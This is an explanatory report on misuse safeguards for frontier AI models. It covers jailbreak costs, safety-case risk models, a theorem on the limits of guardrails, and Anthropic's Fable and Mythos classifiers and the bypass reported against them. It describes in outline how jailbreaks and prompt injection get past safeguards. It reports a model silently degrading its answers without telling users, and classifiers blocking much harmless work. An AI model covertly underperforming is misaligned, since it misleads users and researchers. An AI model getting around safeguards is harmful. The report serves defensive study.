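But attacking some models had become much harder. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first model. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Under these attacks, the first model complied with 98% of requests and the second with 89%.

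The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of models, so it doesn't show how fast the whole industry is improving. Other comparisons in the report show how much protection varied among models of about the same age.

| What the institute compared | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two companies, biological requests | 30 minutes | More than 10 times as long |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological ones | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
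| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The AI Security Institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much a company invests in it. A company can therefore release a much more capable model with weak safeguards, or focus its safeguards on biology and leave other subjects poorly protected.

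The hours of work are also needed only once per attack. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice can copy a published one. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so experts no longer have to do all the searching.

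Figures from later in 2026 vary just as much. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and had found major gaps in every leading model it tested. In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software combined known attack techniques in many ways and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

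| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than about $14,000 |

Grok and Gemini failed against techniques that other companies could already block, so their developers could have prevented these failures. The good results are harder to interpret, because FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks and its cost figures assume a low-effort attacker. With expertise, attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. A skilled person could still find another way into a model that costs more than $14,000 to break with FAR.AI's software.

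An attacker can also choose which model to use. If all four could help with the same crime, strong safeguards on Fable 5 would mostly lead the attacker to use Grok instead. Safeguards protect the public best when the safeguarded model can do something that models that are easier to attack can't. The institute argues that they then give defenders time to prepare before weaker and less protected models catch up, as they usually do.

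### From hours of attack to an estimate of risk

Whether a model is safe enough to release depends on who might attack it, how long they would persist and what they could do if they succeeded, so a company can't decide from a figure such as six hours or $14,000 alone. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), from the AI Security Institute and several other organisations, proposed connecting these questions through a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible route for developers, with the aim of basing release decisions on measured thresholds.

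The method starts with a set of requests that someone would realistically need to make to cause a particular large-scale harm. Skilled red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

The developer measures account bans separately, because constantly losing accounts would slow the red-teamers' search for other weaknesses. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

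Next, the developer estimates how this extra time changes the risk. In the model that Clymer and colleagues propose, the expected harm in a year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts in a year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

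*p*(with safeguards) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(without safeguards) at time *r*/*Q*

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and more people give up first.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack that requires 200 answers from a model. An unprotected model would provide 10 answers a day, so they would need 20 days, and 40 of them would persist that long. Safeguards add 30 days, and only five would persist for the full 50. If 5% of those who finish succeed, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 2 a year to 0.25. If 0.1 a year would have happened without any AI model, the protected model adds 0.15. The developer multiplies this increase by the average damage per successful attack and compares the result with a threshold it has set.

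So a safeguard with known holes can still pass if the holes take long enough to find. But one published jailbreak can cut the extra 30 days to almost nothing overnight, so Clymer and colleagues require the developer to keep red-teaming after release and to watch for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer must also strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk will exceed the threshold. The month is an arbitrary example. In their simulation of a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice who gets access still needs a long time to use it.

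A month would be far too slow for some other harms. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy network took just over five hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge they have no solution for attacks that need only a few requests or can happen quickly.

The written case breaks the overall claim into smaller ones that people can dispute separately. The test requests must be representative. The red-teamers must be more capable than the novices they stand in for, and have good reason to try hard. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the public product, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. Automated attacks make it harder to defend the claim that the red-teamers are more capable than novices, because a novice with the right software may be able to do what recently took an expert a day.

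The method's weakest inputs are its estimates of human behaviour. A red team can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack or how soon they would give up, so the method relies on experts' judgements. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The method's main practical benefit may be that critics can see which guess the conclusion depends on.

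### When a perfect guardrail is possible

Better engineering can lower error rates, but for some rules it can't bring them to zero. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved which rules these are.

Their theorem treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and no others. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given text. The theorem assumes a model that could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

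One direction of the proof is short. If an algorithm can decide the policy, a guard can be exact by running that algorithm on each output and blocking whatever it identifies as forbidden.

For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether the policy forbids a certain text. The guard also needs a prompt, so we try every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces that text. The search must end because the model can produce any text. Given the prompt and the text, the guard then returns the right verdict. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

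Some sensible policies are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can check them correctly in every case. One example is a rule against any program that would ever delete a user's files. For any program *P*, someone could write a new program that first runs *P* where it can't affect the files, then deletes the files. The new program breaks the rule exactly when *P* eventually stops. A perfect check for the rule could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

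A guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only a finite number, say 500, someone could add a list of 500 corrections and get an exact guard, which is impossible for an undecidable policy.

The theorem doesn't determine how often real guardrails make errors, since a guard could be wrong about infinitely many texts that no model ever produces in practice. Amer and colleagues also show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. Such a guard passes only the harmless items on a long but finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. Someone still has to work out correctly which items on the list are harmless.

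The theorem also doesn't rule out an exact guard for a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so in principle the guard could use a complete list of the forbidden ones. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens, so nobody could check them one by one. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the exact guard for every length limit. The proof doesn't show whether a practical guard exists for any particular limit.

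A low average error rate can also hide serious losses if an attacker is choosing the requests. The guardrail in the first example makes 10,049 mistakes in 10 million requests, or 0.100%. If the people sending the 1,000 harmful requests learn to get half of them through, the error rate rises only to 0.105%, but the number of harmful requests that succeed rises from 50 to 500. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about what an output means or causes state a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce such an output.

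Exact enforcement is easier for actions. A monitor that can check and block every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on a defined list of actions. It doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it can wait until the program tries to act. For example, the furniture retailer's refund tool can refuse every refund above $200. This works only if every refund goes through that tool, and the experiments with guardscope showed how easily an agent's actions can bypass a check. Exact enforcement is also harder when the harm lies in the content of an action. If an agent may send emails but never fraudulent ones, something still has to read each email and judge whether it is fraudulent.

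## One model with two levels of guardrails: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most published tests of safeguards compare different companies' models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the guardrails from differences between the models. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, with the same weights but different safeguards. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software.

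Anthropic had limited the earlier Mythos Preview to the same programme in April because the model was skilled at hacking. It said then that it hoped to release a model of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. By June it thought they could, though they were stricter than it wanted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

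### Which requests the classifiers catch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists four subjects that Fable's new classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using Claude's replies to train a rival model) and the development of frontier AI. For cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model, as in Cunningham and colleagues' system.

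The biology and chemistry safeguard was the broadest. At launch, Fable passed most requests about either subject to a weaker model, even those unrelated to weapons. One reason was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams is a very small sample, but the result suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise, which would also help a weapons programme.

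In cybersecurity, Anthropic tried to be more selective. Anthropic later published the four categories it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
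| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A security firm that a bank has hired to break into its network may send the same request as a criminal. The only difference is the bank's permission, which the classifier can't verify, so Fable blocks both requests.

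Anthropic deliberately blocks much of the third category, which it calls a safety margin. The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic also expects the margin to limit the damage from jailbreaks, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches work that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

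Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from its cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware or other hacking, so the fraudster's request for a fake bank message isn't covered. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics, but it doesn't specify which.

### What happens after a flag

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this fallback. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default, with a category giving the reason, and must set up fallback themselves. If the furniture retailer built its assistant on Fable and forgot this step, a customer whose message set off a classifier might see only an error.

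Fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, since someone wrongly flagged while fixing a login page still gets a good answer from Opus 4.8. That probably made it easier for Anthropic to accept so many false alarms. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved any fallback. That figure combines correct flags with mistaken ones, and Anthropic gave no breakdown, so it doesn't show the false positive rate. It is also a rate per session, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that the company's weapons classifiers refused on Sonnet 4.5.

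When a request falls back to Opus 4.8, the user still gets whatever help that model will give. Anthropic compared the models on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, and Anthropic concluded that Fable gave an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

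The classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag a run. The early turns may have been mostly preparation, because Fable made no progress on the attacks when Anthropic tested a version that blocked flagged replies outright. Those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards.

### The hidden safeguard

The classifier for AI development worked differently at first. Anthropic targeted requests about tasks such as building large-scale training systems and designing AI chips because it was concerned that Fable could speed up rival developers with weaker safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable degraded its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI and did not notify the user.

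The advantage of a hidden safeguard is that someone trying to get around it can't tell when it has acted, so they can't learn from each block. But honest users can't tell either, so an engineer might spend days on faulty code that the model could have written correctly, and a researcher testing Fable might record a weakness that the underlying model doesn't have.

The safeguard caused a dispute, and by 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had changed the classifier to trigger an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Fable still wouldn't help with this work, but users could now find out that another model had answered.

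### Testing before the release

Anthropic had offered outside researchers a bounty for ways past the cybersecurity safeguards. The researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside testers, working on long tasks for agents, hadn't found one either, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing.

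Another partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none of the harmful ones, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is a good result, but it covers only known attacks.

A search for universal jailbreaks can also miss smaller problems. A method that works on only one kind of borderline request wouldn't count as universal, and a finding of this sort led to Fable's suspension.

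### Export controls

The US government intervened three days after Fable's release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

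On 12 June, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, effective immediately. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Tom's Hardware notes that it barred even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. It advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

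Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails, returned five days before the heavily guarded Fable 5. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government seems to have been quicker to trust a short list of known users than a classifier guarding a model open to the public.

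Fable returned with an additional classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may reveal something too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so, as with other tests that use fixed attacks, it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

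### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed no unusual capabilities. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had obtained routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

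If those tests were fair, an attacker with the technique would have gained nothing from these flaws. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the answer, and it didn't describe how it prompted the other models. The prompts matter because a model can find a flaw much more easily if it's pointed to the right piece of code. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report, so it doesn't rule out that the same technique would have drawn something more serious from Fable in other software.

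The government cited national security when it imposed the controls, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote of "significant progress" in the talks in a letter to Anthropic about the partial return of Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the old safeguards were already strong when the government imposed the controls.

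Some outside cybersecurity specialists opposed the controls from the start, and *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on 15 June that they were urging the government to lift them. The suspension had taken Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, even though Amazon's finding concerned safeguards that Mythos 5 didn't have.

### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how bad a single bypass is. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale uses four scores to assign one of five levels: 0 (none), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

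| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

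The sum of the scores gives a first level, which later judgement can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, though, the finding is level 0 whatever the other scores are.

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make Fable discover one type of flaw in many programs, including flaws that no other public model can find. The method took months to develop and works about once in fifty tries, and the researcher has told only Anthropic. Capability gain would score high, unless so many of the reported flaws were false that an expert had to sort through them. Breadth would score in the middle, because the method works on many programs but finds only one type of flaw. Ease of weaponisation would score low because the method takes so many tries, and discoverability would score zero because the method isn't public.

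If someone then posted the method online, discoverability would jump to its highest score even though the model hadn't changed. If the researcher had used the method to find a critical flaw in software that millions of people run, Anthropic could raise the level further. A few years later, ordinary scanners might detect all the same flaws. The capability gain would be zero and the finding would drop to level 0, however easy and well known the method had become. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have rated far higher than it would today.

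Capability gain therefore matters more than the other criteria, and Anthropic also relied on it to defend Fable in June. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's finding would probably score zero on this criterion. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to look hard for a weaker model that can do the same thing. But a government that disagreed with the rating could challenge a specific score, which it couldn't do in June.

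### Looser blocks and the 5.1 versions

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, which cut blocks by about 85%. This suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped work Anthropic was willing to allow.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again as two forms of one model. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a change in the cybersecurity rules. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work from those. Anthropic expected far fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch, though more than with Claude Opus 5, a less capable model released in between.

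Outside testers again found no universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required an exploit for a publicly documented flaw, and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers got a working exploit in four sessions, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. Even so, Fable's classifiers did not monitor how the other model used Fable's answers.

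The 5.1 release also gives a measure of how much the guardrails reduce performance in ordinary work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of its attempts and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points. The June versions had a smaller gap, at 45% and 42%. The most likely cause of Fable's lower scores is that classifiers interrupted some of its attempts. For most other tests, Anthropic lists a single score for both Mythos and Fable.

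How often fallback happens depends on the task. In Toolathlon, a test of office and data work, 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts fell back to another model, and the classifiers ended four more attempts. In a test where teams of agents rebuilt whole programs from compiled copies, another model took over for at least one turn in 72% of runs, but for fewer than 1% of all turns. An office worker might never notice guardrails that a programmer runs into every day, because even rare flags add up over a long run.

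Fallback can also make behaviour slightly worse. With the production safeguards on, Anthropic ran about 720 automated test sessions per model, each generally containing many simulated conversations. Several measures declined slightly when Fable 5.1 handed over to an older model. The older models were less well behaved, though they were also less able to help with anything dangerous.

### What the two forms can and can't separate

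Fable and Mythos share their weights, so a difference between them on the same test must come from what surrounds the model. Comparing them is therefore useful for measuring how much work the guardrails interrupt and how much dangerous ability they keep from the public.

Comparing the two models can't show whether guardrails protect better than safety training, because both have had the same safety training. Anthropic would also need to test a copy of the model without that training, both with and without the classifiers. In the simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 without cybersecurity classifiers cooperated with forbidden hacking only slightly more than Fable 5.1 did, presumably because its training already stopped most of those requests. But this was a broad audit of behaviour, and a determined attacker might have found a much larger difference.

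"Mythos" also doesn't always mean a model without guardrails, so a comparison is only informative if it specifies which safeguards were on. Anthropic switched off all the safeguards for its hacking benchmarks, but in the simulated conversations Mythos 5.1 kept every classifier except the ones for cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to give biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

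The system prompt can also distort the results. With no classifiers running, Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt and 99.53% when it had the one from Anthropic's public app. Someone who compared the app with Mythos running without a system prompt might credit the classifiers with an improvement that came from the prompt.

Figures from real use would be harder still to interpret. Anthropic vets Mythos users before giving them access, so a low rate of misuse among them wouldn't show that the public could safely use the same model.

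### The pause in November

In June 2026, Anthropic accepted extra false alarms from its misuse classifiers to release Fable sooner. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until the classifiers improve.

Meanwhile, attackers had more to gain from each request that the classifiers missed, because the strongest model had pulled further ahead of the one that handles flagged requests. Anthropic tests its models on flaws in an old version of Firefox with some of the browser's defences removed. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98%. Opus 5 did so in 52.4%.

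## Guardrails and safety training compared as protection against misuse

Comparing Fable with Mythos doesn't show how much their safety training protects against misuse, but a few other experiments have varied both the training and the guardrails. Operators also have to weigh practical differences that an attack success rate doesn't measure.

### Seven practical differences

| Criterion | Safety training | Guardrails |
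|---|---|---|
| Information available | The conversation, plus whatever the platform adds to it | Depends on the check: text, activations, proposed actions, account records or other sessions |
| Speed of correction | Slow, often not until the next model | Minutes for a rule, days or weeks for a classifier |
| Failure on new requests | Often copes with new wording, but good behaviour may not carry over to a new kind of task | Rules miss whatever nobody listed, and classifiers are unreliable outside their training data |
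| Cost per request | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for a rule or probe, much more for a large checking model |
| Effect on harmless users | Needless refusals and overcautious answers | Blocks, delays or an answer from a weaker model |
| Differences between users | Everyone gets the same weights, but the model can respond to a warning about a user | Easy to loosen or tighten for each account |
| Testing by outsiders | Easy with open weights, otherwise only the developer can switch the guardrails off | Easy with a published guard, otherwise only through the finished product |

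A guardrail filter that reads one message at a time has less information than a model with the whole conversation. But the platform also has account and login records, which the model lacks.

The platform can pass some of this information to the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the platform has flagged as potentially high-risk. This safeguard needs both the platform's warning and the training that determines how the model responds to it.

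Corrections outside the weights are usually much faster than retraining. Anthropic had an extra classifier running on Fable 5 less than three weeks after the US government restricted the model. When Anthropic's tests of the same model found problems in some areas of child safety, the company mostly addressed them by changing the Claude.ai app's system prompt and left the training fix to future models. A system prompt isn't a guardrail, though it is just as quick to edit, but it protects only the products that use it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the app's safety instructions than when developers used it without a system prompt.

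Both defences get worse on unfamiliar requests. In Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a set of 174 fixed rules missed about 6% of dangerous agent actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to improve them. It missed 53% in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for. Training can do better. With no classifiers running, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test design may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI builds at least some of its jailbreak tests from prompts designed to beat its earlier models. But half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra was not just recognising attacks it had practised on.

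A guardrail's design can matter as much to harmless users as its accuracy. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, found that the same detection model raised far fewer false alarms when it read the reply as well as the prompt. However, the main model has to write the reply before the guardrail can check it.

Outsiders can rarely test guardrails and safety training separately in a closed model. Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to study, including attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that criminals may use open-weight models to find flaws that also exist in similar closed models, without the closed models' providers watching.

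### The arithmetic of two layers

When a platform has both defences, a harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail:

P(harm gets through) = P(model complies) × P(guardrail misses, given that the model complied)

Suppose the model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the guardrail, tested by itself, misses 5%. The share that gets past both depends on whether they fail on the same requests.

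| Of 1,000 harmful requests | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model would comply | 100 | 100 |
| Guardrail would miss | 50 | 50 |
| Both fail | 5 (0.5%) | 50 (5%) |

In the right-hand column, the guardrail misses half of the requests that fool the model and catches all the others. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, so a vendor's test would give the same figure in both cases. The model's training adds no protection in this case, because the guardrail alone would have let the same 50 requests through.

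Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that check the same input:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures. With rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the chance that both fail from 0.5% to about 1.8%. The overlapping case has a correlation of about 0.69, the highest these two rates allow.

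Layering is standard advice, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual reason, that no single technique is reliable enough. But, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". There are good reasons to expect the layers' failures to overlap. A harmful request that looks innocent may fool both the model and the guard. Many guards are also trained on refusals from safety-trained models, which Feng and colleagues found can leave the guards with systematic blind spots.

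Yang measured the overlap between guardrails on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Rules and language models make different mistakes, so combining them worked about as well as multiplying their error rates would predict. Two language models made many of the same mistakes, and choosing them from different companies helped little. Yang's experiment didn't include the protected model's own refusals, but it suggests that a language-model guard may share more weaknesses with that model than a fixed rule would. However, the experiment drew its actions from fixed collections, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them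 matched.

### What happens when researchers vary both

Alotaibi and Ahmed came closer to a direct comparison. They attacked two open models from 2023: Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. They tested each model with and without a guard model that checked both prompts and replies. They used an automated search to look for a successful attack for each of 100 harmful requests, and ran the whole search three times.

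| Attack success rate | Weaker training (Vicuna) | Stronger training (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 74% | 15% |
| Guard model | 3% | 1% |

If the guard let through the same share of otherwise successful attacks on both models, about 0.6% of attacks on Llama 2 would succeed with the guard in place. The measured rate was 1.3%, or 4 of 300 attempts instead of about 2. That difference is too small to show whether the guard tends to miss the same attacks as safety training. The models also differ in more than their safety training.

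Vicuna with the guard did better in this test than Llama 2 with its stronger training, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, Llama 2 refused half without the guard. Vicuna refused 8% without the guard and 26% with it.

The guard made little measurable difference when another language model wrote and revised the attacks, although it had seemed to stop nearly all of the earlier ones. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguard and 19% with the guard, using about a thirtieth as many attempts as the earlier attack. The attacker got more search time against the guarded model, so the guard may have helped more than these figures suggest.

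Alotaibi and Ahmed also stacked six weaker safeguards on Vicuna without the guard model. Based on which requests got past each safeguard separately, they expected 47% of attacks to beat the whole stack, but 57% did. With the guard model added, the stack refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with the 60% implied by the separate results. Some safeguards changed the input or reply that others checked, which caused refusals that none of them caused alone. An operator therefore has to test the assembled system for false alarms as well as attacks.

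Safety training still helps when other defences are present. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) applied the same defences to a safety-trained Llama 3.1 model and to an unaligned one. The safety-trained model had the lower attack success rate with every defence.

Results for frontier models vary widely with the threat. Anthropic's first classifiers stopped nearly all of the automated chemical-weapons jailbreaks that succeeded against safety training alone. Safeguards helped much less in a prompt injection test, described by VentureBeat, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the chance that an attack had succeeded was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards.

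Guardrails also help mainly against the threat they target. In Gray Swan's prompt injection results, reported by The Decoder, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.8% of the time against Fable 5. Fable's extra classifiers target misuse by its users, so there was no reason to expect them to reduce prompt injection.

### Where to put the effort

OpenAI is the clearest advocate of training as the foundation for preventing a model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. In that context, it calls alignment its "primary lever" and says of its monitoring that "these safeguards cannot replace good alignment". Against malicious users, it combines refusals, classifiers and later investigation. After strengthening the classifiers for GPT-5.6, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra, so it evidently thought training could add protection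 even with good classifiers in place.

There is also a theoretical case against relying on filters. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and replies can be computationally infeasible. It concludes that nobody can align a model purely from outside, because intelligence and judgement can't be separated. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how often real filters fail. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals, whereas the probes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use read them.

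The opposite view is that filters provide most of the protection against experts. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the whole system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on the strength of the classifiers, and on that basis they compared two classifier designs that were guarding different Claude models. For chemical and biological weapons, the evidence favours this view, although most of it comes from the company that built the classifiers. A specialised classifier has one narrow job, and its developer can retrain it on each new attack without changing how the model handles everything else.

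Most misuse falls outside those few subjects. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud, for example. A request for a fake bank message may go through only a general filter, or none, in which case the model's training probably provides most of the protection. So both views may be right, but about different kinds of harm.

A third group argues that neither defence is enough for agents without hard limits on what the agents can do. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls model alignment a single point of failure and recommends using filters, tool restrictions, sandboxes and human approval together. It assumes that these layers work independently, but Alotaibi and Ahmed's results give reason to doubt this. There is better support for checking each action right before it happens. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails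 for AI systems that control simulated robots. One guardrail checked every movement against safety rules just before the robot made it, and could stop dangerous behaviour even when the malicious instruction had passed all the earlier checks.

### Can training make an agent's actions safe?

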